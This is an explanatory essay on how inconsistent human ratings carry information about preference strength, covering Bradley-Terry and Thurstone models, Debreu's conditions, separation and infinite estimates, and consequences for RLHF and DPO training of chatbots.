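# Annotator inconsistency as information for learning algorithms

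## What does a learning algorithm take from human judgments?

Annotator inconsistency is the tendency of people who label, score or compare things to contradict themselves, disagree with one another and waver. It concerns anyone who trains a computer system on human judgments, especially companies that build chatbots. These companies pay people, known as raters or annotators, to compare a model's answers, and then train the model to produce answers like those the raters preferred. Engineers mostly treat inconsistent ratings as noise. But in several models used by statisticians who study choice, the rate at which people's answers conflict is the evidence for how far apart two options are.

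Suppose a hundred raters compare two answers, A and B, to a medical question, and 97 pick A. The same raters then compare two poems, also labelled A and B, and 60 pick A. A dataset that stores only the winner records both results as "A is better". Someone who uses the dataset later cannot tell that nearly everyone picked the first A, or that the second would have lost if eleven of its supporters had changed their minds. Whether this missing information matters depends on what the algorithm has to do with the label.

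### Order and size

The label "A is better" carries only ordinal information, which is information about which item is better. Cardinal information is about how large the differences are. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three answers in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100, so ordinal information alone can't distinguish the two sets. Cardinal information can, because the gaps between successive scores are equal in the first set, while in the second set the larger gap is 98 times the smaller. Cardinal information still doesn't determine the zero point or the unit, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

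The scores are latent utilities, which are unobserved numbers that a model assigns to items to explain people's choices. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual connection between utilities and preferences. A person prefers x to y when the utility of x is higher, and the difference between the two utilities is the preference strength, or how much better x is than y for that person. A single binary choice shows only the direction of the preference. If someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, those choices alone don't show which preference is stronger.

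Knowing which option a rater prefers is often enough, but when outcomes are uncertain, the algorithm also needs to know how strong the preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that must choose between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. Suppose the good outcome is worth 10, the catastrophe is worth 0, and the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, for an average of 9. The system should take the risk if the mediocre outcome is worth 6 but not if it is worth 9.5, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Preference strength also helps with comparisons that nobody made. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, she presumably prefers B to C.

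Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score a chatbot's outputs, only has to rank responses correctly. Its purpose, in their view, is to find the good response, so any score that keeps the true order will do. They are right about a system that writes ten answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one. But when a chatbot is trained against the scores, the sizes of the differences between them also matter.

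### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual route from choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have also used to rank sports teams:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the latent utilities of the two items, which chatbot engineers call rewards. The log-odds of picking A (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) equal the difference in utility. If the utilities are equal, the rater has a 50 percent chance of picking either item. A gap of about 0.4 gives the 60 percent for the poems, and a gap of about 3.5 gives the 97 percent for the medical answers. In this model, the size of the gap comes from how the judgments split, which a dataset that records only winners leaves out.

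The formula makes strong assumptions. It gives each response one number, so a single scale has to combine accuracy, tone, length and whatever else the rater cared about. It rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also assumes that the randomness has the same typical size for every pair and every rater, and that the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two utilities. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

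Zhao defends the model as a convenience that gives engineers a simple quantity to minimise, not as a full account of how people judge. Lambert is more critical in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. He cites the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), which lists the conditions under which one utility function can represent a person's preferences, and finds that essentially none of them hold for human feedback on chatbots. Preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

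The formula also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each rater is perfectly predictable, with a personal bias for or against each response, and that chance only determines which rater gets the question. They add that the same formula can be derived from fixed scores and randomness in the act of judging. Choice rates alone, without a record of who gave each answer, are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

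### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to score well on a reward that another model has learned from human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) popularised the method with InstructGPT, an OpenAI system, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four outputs and 36 for nine, and the reward model learned to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty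 for drifting from its starting version. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The penalty is why sizes matter in training. Zhao derives the ideal end point of that last step:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rewards fit the hundred raters exactly, training multiplies the odds of the better medical answer against the worse one by about 32, and those of the better poem by 1.5. Changing the sizes of the gaps between rewards changes the resulting chatbot even if the order of the rewards stays the same, so the argument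 that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly does not apply here.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same mathematics but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Solving the equation for the reward of a response gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between rewards, so that term cancels. An engineer can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model to the comparisons. DPO uses the same data as before and makes the same assumptions about the people who supplied them.

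Those data usually contain little information about each pair. Some companies ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, running from A far better to B far better. But he reports that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for training. Most pairs also get only one judgment. Ouyang and colleagues write that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons", and the pairs taken from one contractor's ranking cannot contradict each other. *Are You Sure?* (2024) describes a similar procedure for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, where one person sees two responses and picks the better one.

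Chatbot Arena can collect many comparisons per item because it scores whole chatbots. Sun and colleagues count 130 chatbots in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling the items are single responses, and each is typically compared with only one other response, once. Such a pair has one rater's pick rather than a split of votes, so the reward model has to infer the strength of any preference by generalising from other pairs.

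### Four things called noise

Engineers who call ratings noisy may mean any of four things, only some of which concern the items being compared.

Raters can contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found someone who scored the same reply to "Hello" three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100. They also collected 683 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, in which one rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. Their figure for a second dataset, PluriHarms, is 36 percent, but this overstates self-contradiction because it includes prompts that differ in how harmful they are. Among prompts with the same meaning, 29 percent of the paired scores were more than 15 points apart.

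Ghafouri and colleagues think some inconsistent judgments are still useful for training. If a rater picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, they accept that she has a weak preference, which an engineer can measure and defensibly train on. But the rater who scored the greeting three times probably had no opinion about it, and averaging her scores will not produce one. They examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 of them as having no underlying opinion. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed her opinion on the spot, influenced by whatever she happened to notice. They sorted the cases by their own reading of the content, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

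Raters can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied this in two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Leaving aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent, raters picked different winners in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, both responses answered whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Length played a part in about four disagreements in ten. The researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed only moderately on them, but their main conclusion, that most of these splits come from taste or from unclear requests, fits the examples they print. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds differing values as a cause, and notes that standard RLHF still fits one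 reward to everybody's pooled judgments. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead try to learn the split itself. They train a set of reward functions so that the share of functions favouring a response matches the share of raters who favoured it.

Hesitation is easier to miss because it doesn't change the label. Two raters may both choose A, even if one spends a minute on the poems and the other two seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues report that faster answers often go with stronger preferences, though slow readers and long texts make the pattern less clear. Unlike contradiction or disagreement, hesitation can show up in a single judgment if the response time was recorded.

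The last kind of inconsistency is carelessness. One PRISM rater gave 47 and later 1 to a reply that repeated the user's prompt, most likely because she had not read it when she gave the 47. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and interface design among the things that change human judgments. An engineer can learn something about the rater's state from errors like these, but very little about the two responses. Carelessness does not explain every inconsistency, however. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

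Neither a stored winner nor a bare percentage shows why the raters disagreed. The 60 votes for the first poem could come from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards it and would each pick it six times in ten. They could also come from sixty people who love it and forty who hate it. Or twenty attentive raters might all have preferred it while the other eighty clicked at random. Bradley-Terry gives the same gap of 0.4 in all three cases. That gap describes the first group fairly well, but it describes nobody in the second and badly understates how clear the choice was to the twenty attentive raters in the third.

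Whether inconsistency is worth keeping may depend on the kind. The general question is what an algorithm can learn from how raters' answers conflict, and whether it could learn the same from raters whose answers never conflicted. For RLHF, the practical question is whether developers are cleaning the data or removing something that training needs when they take majority votes, filter out unreliable raters or push raters towards consensus.

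## How can inconsistent choices show how large a difference is?

Psychologists have long used people's inconsistent answers to measure things that no instrument can. In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner proposed a unit for measuring sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels. His unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. Ernst Weber had already found that this change is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 can also just tell 204 from 200. Fechner counted each such step as an equal increase in sensation and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight.

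But detection has no sharp threshold. The same person will sometimes get 101 grams right and sometimes get 103 wrong, and her success rate climbs smoothly as the difference grows. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927) that nobody had found a smallest noticeable difference. Experimenters chose a success rate, 75 percent, and called the difference that produced it the smallest noticeable one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from the same year, Thurstone added that the unit exists only because people are inconsistent and may give two different answers when they judge the same pair twice.

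### Thurstone's law

Thurstone used the inconsistency of judgments as the unit of measurement. A teacher comparing samples of handwriting, for example, might find a sample slightly better or worse each time she looks at it. The average of these impressions is the sample's place on the scale, and Thurstone called their standard deviation its discriminal dispersion. When she compares two samples, she picks the one that looks better at that moment. She often reverses herself if their averages are close together, because her impressions overlap, but rarely if they are far apart. Samples on which she reverses herself more often therefore belong closer together on the scale. This works even though the quality of handwriting, unlike weight, can't be measured physically.

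The simplest version of the law, Case V, assumes that every sample has the same dispersion and that the impressions of two samples vary independently:

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\; x_{12}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the places of the two samples, in units of the dispersion, and $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve that corresponds to the share of comparisons sample 1 won. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both impressions vary, so their difference varies more than either alone. A sample that wins 76 percent of comparisons is one unit ahead, and one that wins 92 percent is two units ahead.

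Thurstone wrote the law for one person who judges each pair many times. He thought it would also work for a group whose members each judge a pair once, provided the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". The group of sixty people who love a poem and forty who hate it would not meet that condition.

The assumption of equal dispersions also matters. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of his 1927 papers, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where B's dispersion is one and a half times A's and C's is one and a half times B's. He placed B above A by A's dispersion, and C above B by B's dispersion. People would then prefer B to A and C to B at the same rate, 71 percent, although the second gap is one and a half times the first. For a similar reason, he argued in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, data can confirm Weber's law about which changes people detect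 without confirming Fechner's law about how sensation grows.

### Utility plus noise

Economists know the same idea as the random utility model. Each item has a fixed latent utility $r$. Each time a person considers the item, chance adds some noise $\varepsilon$, and she chooses the item with the higher total. She picks A over B when $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ is greater than $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, or in other words when the noise favours B by less than A's lead:

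$$P(A \succ B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B) = F(r_A - r_B)$$

$F$ gives the probability that the difference between the two noise terms falls below a given number. Noise is less likely to overturn a larger lead, so the curve rises with the gap, and a statistician who knows the curve can invert it to get the gap from a choice rate. Without noise, a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 100 would both produce A every time, and she could not tell the size of the gap from these unanimous answers.

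The shape of the noise determines the formula. If each noise term follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, the difference between two of them follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and reading that curve backwards gives Thurstone's Case V. The Bradley-Terry formula needs a different curve, the Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided and approximates the largest of many random draws. With Gumbel noise, the chance that B's total falls below a level $x$ is $\exp(-e^{r_B - x})$. To find the chance that A wins, take each level that A's total might reach, multiply its probability density by the chance that B falls below it, and add up the results. Writing $t$ for $e^{-x}$ makes the sum easy to solve:

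$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_A}\, e^{-(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})t}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues explain why the noise should be added to each response rather than to each pair. The difference between A and C has to equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, but two independent draws from the Bradley-Terry curve do not add up to a third draw from it. Adding Gumbel noise to each response avoids this problem because the last two differences both include B's noise, so they are not independent.

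In practice the two formulas are hard to tell apart. Andrich (1978) notes in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* that, after a change of unit, their probabilities never differ by as much as 0.01. He adds that Bradley and Terry, and later the psychologist Duncan Luce, proposed their version without any theory of fluctuating impressions, so a good fit is poor evidence that people's impressions vary with Gumbel noise. But the estimated gap depends most on the assumed noise when choices are nearly unanimous, because a small difference in probability can then become a large difference in the gap. A pair that splits 99.9 to 0.1 has a gap 17 times that of a pair that splits 60 to 40 on the Bradley-Terry curve, but only 12 times on Thurstone's.

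Engineers can also let the noise vary from one response to another, as Thurstone's general law does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the quality of every response follows a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed shape. Its reward model instead learns a separate distribution over a set of ratings for each response. This distribution can be wide for a response that raters find hard to judge, or have two peaks for one that divides them.

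### Predicting a third choice rate

In the Bradley-Terry model, utility gaps of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to choosing the higher-utility option about 73, 88 and 95 percent of the time. The gaps grow in equal steps, but the percentages rise by 15 points and then by only 7, so differences in percentages don't measure differences in utility.

The model also predicts the results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and A should beat C 88 percent of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since 2.7 to 1 times 2.7 to 1 is about 7.4 to 1. An experimenter can test this prediction by collecting comparisons of A and C. If A wins only 75 percent of them, one scale with constant Gumbel noise cannot explain the data. With perfectly consistent raters, she could test only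 the order, because A would beat B, B would beat C and A would beat C every time, whatever the gaps were.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes Luce's general form of this test. For any three items, the chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate comparisons must equal the chance of picking B over A, C over B and A over C. Here both chances are about 6.4 percent. Luce showed that when every choice probability is above zero, choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula if and only if they pass this test for all triples.

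But a failure doesn't rule out every random utility model. With normal noise, the same two rates of 73 percent imply 89 percent for the third pair, and other kinds of noise would give other numbers. This raises the question of whether anyone can measure gaps without first assuming a noise curve.

### Debreu's conditions

The economist Gerard Debreu answered this question in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He looked for a scale on which A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when the gap between A and B is at least as large as the gap between C and D. On such a scale, choice rates rise with the gap, but how they rise isn't fixed in advance. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes Debreu's result as a simple set of conditions sufficient for such a scale to exist.

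Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list three conditions. The most important is the quadruple condition: if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats D. If $r_A - r_B$ is at least $r_C - r_D$, rearranging gives that $r_A - r_C$ is at least $r_B - r_D$, so choice rates that break the rule can't come from differences on any scale. The second condition requires that if B beats A 60 percent of the time and C beats A 80 percent of the time, then for every rate in between, some item must beat A at that rate. The third requires the rate at which A beats C to vary continuously with the rates at which A beats B and B beats C.

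If choices meet these conditions, the scale is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The ratio of two gaps is therefore fixed, and "twice as far apart" has a definite meaning. For example, if A beats M exactly as often as M beats B, then M lies halfway between A and B, whatever the noise looks like. An experimenter who keeps finding midpoints can divide the gap between A and B into quarters and eighths, then use these divisions to measure how choice rates rise with the size of a gap.

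She needs many items to do this. Suppose she has only three, and A beats C most often, A beats B less often, and B beats C least often, though still more than half the time. Then she knows only that B lies between A and C, and closer to C. In reward modelling, each response is rarely compared more than once, so engineers use an assumed formula in place of the complete set of choice rates that Debreu relied on.

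Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out that the scale is unique only if everyone agrees to compare differences. Replacing each utility $r$ with $e^r$ and comparing ratios instead fits every choice rate equally well. Equally spaced scores of 0, 1 and 2 then become about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, each about 2.7 times the one before. The choice of scale matters when an algorithm averages scores, as RLHF does. A response that is equally likely to score 0 or 2 has the same average as one that always scores 1, but on the new scale it averages 4.2 and the other averages 2.7. Choice rates don't determine which average to use, and Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the differences represent preference strength at all.

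Debreu's approach also needs choice rates above 0 and below 100 percent. Davidson and Marschak give the example of someone who always takes six cents over five and 5,000 dollars over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal differences in value, the extra cent would be worth as much to her as the 5,000 dollars, which they call "intuitively absurd". Psychologists already had a saying that differences noticed equally often are equal, unless they are always or never noticed.

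### Do real choices meet the conditions?

Davidson and Marschak tried to find out with 17 Stanford students and small bets. In a pilot study, they offered the same pairs of bets repeatedly, and the students nearly always repeated their earlier choices. The students' remarks suggested that they remembered those choices. Almost every choice rate would have been 0 or 100 percent, even though the bets were close in value. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore never offered a student the same pair twice. Instead, they counted cycles in sets of three bets, in which a student chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

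Random choices would have produced an average of 19 cycles in each student's 76 sets. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The researchers expected about 10.5 cycles if choices met this condition. The students averaged 10.4, and all but two passed individually. This is encouraging, but the test was weak. The researchers calculated the expected figure by assuming that all the permitted combinations of choice rates were equally likely, and a count of cycles can't show whether A beats C 88 percent of the time or 80. The bets were also very similar, which probably made them unusually easy to place on one scale.

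When items differ in kind, strong transitivity often fails. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 percent against the other. The same difference in area corresponds to 1.7 Bradley-Terry units in one comparison and 0.7 in the other.

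The choices of female túngara frogs, which pick mates by their calls, also depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In hundreds of trials by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan (2015), the frogs chose call B over call A 63 percent of the time and A over C 84 percent of the time. From these rates, the model predicts that they would choose B over C about 90 percent of the time, but they did so in only 69 percent of trials.

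He and Natenzon trace these failures to differences in how easily people, or frogs, can compare two options. They retell an example, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, of a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the matter, yet the child immediately prefers the bicycle with the bell to an identical one without it. Judged by the first comparison the bell is worth almost nothing, and judged by the second it is worth a great deal. The formula they study, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, allows for this by dividing the utility gap by a distance $d$ between the two options:

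$$P(A \succ B) = F\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

A small gap in utility is enough to produce a consistent choice between two bicycles, which are close together, but it barely changes the odds between a bicycle and a pony, which are far apart. The formula accommodates the rectangles, the frogs and the child, but it makes inconsistency much less informative. If A beats B and B beats C 73 percent of the time, it predicts only that A beats C at least 73 percent of the time. He and Natenzon also show that choices among a finite set of options cannot uniquely determine the utilities and distances, though they reveal the order of the utilities and something about the order of the distances. Recovering sizes requires further assumptions, and Bradley-Terry assumes that every pair is equally easy to compare.

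### Noise as the unit of measurement

Even when all pairs are equally easy to compare, choice rates don't reveal the utility gap by itself. With Gumbel noise of scale $s$, the formula becomes:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/s}}$$

A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives a choice rate of 73 percent, and so does a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2. Multiplying every gap and the noise scale by the same number leaves all choice rates unchanged, so even unlimited data would identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise. The usual remedy is to set the noise scale $s$ to 1 and measure utilities in that unit, which Andrich describes as an arbitrary choice. Thurstone did the same when he gave one specimen a dispersion of 1. An estimated reward gap of 3 therefore means three times the noise scale, and doesn't show whether the noise was large or small.

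Measuring gaps in units of noise causes little trouble within one dataset, because the unit cancels when you divide one gap by another. Comparing two raters is harder. Suppose one rater picks the more accurate of two answers 73 percent of the time and another does so 95 percent of the time, giving estimated gaps of 1 and 3. The second rater may care more about accuracy, or both may care equally while the first is three times as noisy, perhaps because she is tired or reads quickly.

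Comparing more pairs only partly helps to separate differences in noise from differences in preference. If the first rater's gap for politeness is 0.5 and the second's is 1.5, both care twice as much about accuracy as about politeness, and a difference in noise alone could explain why their gaps differ. If the second rater's gap for politeness is also 0.5, the raters' relative preferences must differ, because a difference in noise alone would scale all her gaps by the same factor.

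Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this reasoning into a statistical test in 1993, for researchers who study consumer choice. The researcher fits separate utilities to each group's data, then fits a single set of utilities to both, with one extra number that allows one group's data to be noisier than the other's. If the shared utilities fit almost as well as the separate ones, the two groups may have the same relative preferences, and she then tests whether their noise scales are equal. Without the first test, she might conclude, for example, that one group cares more about price when its members only answered more carefully.

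Later models allow the noise scale to vary from person to person. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, discuss the argument that much of the apparent variation in taste comes from some people choosing more randomly than others, which shrinks all their estimated weights together. They combined variation in taste and variation in randomness in one model and compared it with simpler ones on ten datasets. But Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that even a model that includes both may fail to separate the two.

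In RLHF, a change in the raters' noise has the same effect as a change in $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a company replaces its raters with ones who have the same preferences but are twice as noisy, every estimated gap halves. For the two medical answers that the original raters split 97 to 3, the gap falls from 3.5 to about 1.7, and with $\beta$ at 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 6 instead of 32. Halving $\beta$ would restore the original result. But if careful raters judge the medical answers and hurried ones judge the poems, no single value of $\beta$ corrects both, and training will change the chatbot more on medicine than on poetry simply because the medical raters were more careful.

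## What happens to the estimates when raters never disagree?

Estimated gaps grow as raters become more consistent, because the gaps are measured in units of the raters' noise. If the raters never contradict themselves or each other, the estimates become infinite.

Suppose four raters compare A and B, and three of them pick A. Statisticians usually estimate the gap by maximum likelihood, choosing the gap that makes the observed answers most probable. If $p$ is the chance of picking A, the probability of these four answers is $p^3(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 3/4. That means odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A larger gap would make the three picks of A more probable but the one pick of B less probable, and above 1.1 the loss outweighs the gain.

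Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and all ten pick A. The probability of their answers is $p^{10}$, which is 28 percent if the gap is 2, 83 percent if it is 4 and 98 percent if it is 6. Because no one picked B, a larger gap always fits better, so no finite estimate exists. If the gap were zero, all ten raters would pick A only about once in a thousand tries. The gap is therefore probably not tiny, but the answers put no upper limit on it.

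### The condition for finite estimates

With more than two items, a few contradictions in the right places are enough to keep the estimates finite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain the rule in terms of teams and games. Every team has a finite estimate unless the teams can be divided into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the proof to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957. They also give an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other item.

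Suppose raters compare each pair among A, B and C ten times, and always pick A over B, B over C and A over C. All the estimated gaps are infinite. If one of the 30 answers changes, so that C beats A once, the wins form a cycle (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A) and the gaps become finite. The estimated gaps between A and B and between B and C are then both 2.3. If C beats A twice, both drop to 1.6. When raters are nearly consistent, the sizes of the gaps therefore depend on a few answers, and one accidental click can change them a lot.

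Statisticians know this problem as separation in logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. Butler and Whelan apply a classification that Albert and Anderson published in 1984. The 30 consistent answers are an example of complete separation, in which some set of scores predicts every answer correctly. In quasi-complete separation, only some of the gaps are infinite. For example, if raters split over A and B but always prefer both to C, the gap between A and B is finite, but C is infinitely far below them.

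Reward model training data contain so few repeated judgments that the data would be completely separated if every response had its own freely adjustable score. A reward model can still produce finite scores because one network scores every response. If one rater prefers the longer of two answers and another prefers the shorter answer in a similar pair, the network may be unable to fit both judgments perfectly. But a network large enough to memorise each pair can fit all the judgments, which then put no limit on the gaps between scores.

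### What sets the size instead

Software still returns a number when the best estimate is infinite. Many programs improve an estimate step by step until it stops changing or they reach a limit on the number of steps. Butler and Whelan note that when a program reaches its limit, it's usually because some estimates don't exist. The reported gap then depends on that limit.

Most engineers add a regularisation penalty, which makes large scores costly. A common one subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the square of the gap from the logarithm of the likelihood, where $\lambda$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. The weight matters little when the raters split and a great deal when they agree:

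| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Estimated gap if 30 pick A and 10 pick B | Estimated gap if all 10 pick A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 5.2 |

As the penalty weakens, the estimate in the middle column settles at $\ln 3$, the value implied by the raters' answers, while the estimate in the last column keeps growing. A Bayesian statistician gets the same estimates by assuming beforehand that the gap is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, 3.2 or 10. When the raters are unanimous, her estimate mostly reflects that assumption.

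Other remedies also depend on a number that the analyst picks. Bong and Rinaldo discuss earlier work that guarantees an estimate by bounding the scores, but object that analysts rarely know what the bound should be. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead alters the record of wins and losses so that the required chains always exist, in effect adding contradictions that the raters didn't supply. Crediting A and B with half an extra win each changes a record of 10 to 0 into 10.5 to 0.5, and the gap becomes 3.0. With a tenth of a win each, the gap is 4.6.

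An engineer can also limit the gap by stopping training early. If she fits a unanimous pair by adjusting the gap in small steps, the steps shrink as the fit improves, and the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap, even with no new ratings.

None of these remedies can recover the true spacing of the items, because perfectly consistent answers show only their order.

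### Too much noise

Noisier raters are not always better either. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown number. For one Bradley-Terry comparison, the Fisher information about the gap between the two items is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the better item wins. It is 0.25 when the raters split evenly and about 0.018 when the gap is 4. The typical error of an estimate is about one over the square root of the total information, so measuring a gap of 4 to within about 0.2 takes roughly 1,400 comparisons, compared with about 100 for a gap near zero.

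These figures treat the noise scale as 1. If it is $s$, the comparisons measure only the gap divided by $s$, and converting that ratio back into a gap multiplies any error by $s$. The information about the gap itself is therefore:

$$I = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}$$

When $s$ is very small, $p$ is almost 1 and the top of the fraction nearly vanishes. When $s$ is very large, the choices are close to coin tosses and the bottom of the fraction is huge. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed for a typical error of 10 percent of the gap, assuming that the analyst knows the noise scale:

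| Noise scale, as a multiple of the gap | How often the better item wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 22,000 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 350 |
| 0.42 | 92% | 230 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 40,000 |

The best noise scale is a little under half the gap. In the first row, the analyst can expect only one upset in 22,000 comparisons. More than a third of the time, she would see none and get an infinite estimate.

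No single noise scale suits every pair. Noise that is ideal for measuring a gap of 1 produces near-unanimous answers when the gap is 10. An analyst can instead compare items that are close together and add up the gaps. A chess champion can have a finite rating without ever losing to a beginner, as long as the champion sometimes loses to strong players, who sometimes lose to weaker ones, and so on down to the beginner. Bong and Rinaldo prove that finite estimates are likely to exist if the comparisons supply enough Fisher information to connect all the items, even if the best and worst items are very far apart.

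### Unanimous raters and DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what separation does to a chatbot. They consider two responses, one of which every rater prefers. Under Bradley-Terry, this 100 percent preference rate implies an infinite reward gap. Training divides the gap by $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, so a stronger penalty restrains training when the gap is finite. For the two medical answers, whose gap is about 3.5, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 cuts the factor by which training multiplies the odds from about 32 to 1.4. But an infinite gap divided by 10 is still infinite, so the ideal end point of training gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the penalty.

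An infinite gap has the same effect as removing the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes training without any penalty, where the chatbot always gives the response with the highest reward and minority preferences have no effect on it.

This can happen even when people don't all agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if 80 percent of people prefer a response, a small sample may show 100 percent. Three raters would all pick it about half the time. A single rater always produces a rate of 0 or 100 percent, and most pairs in RLHF data have only one rater.

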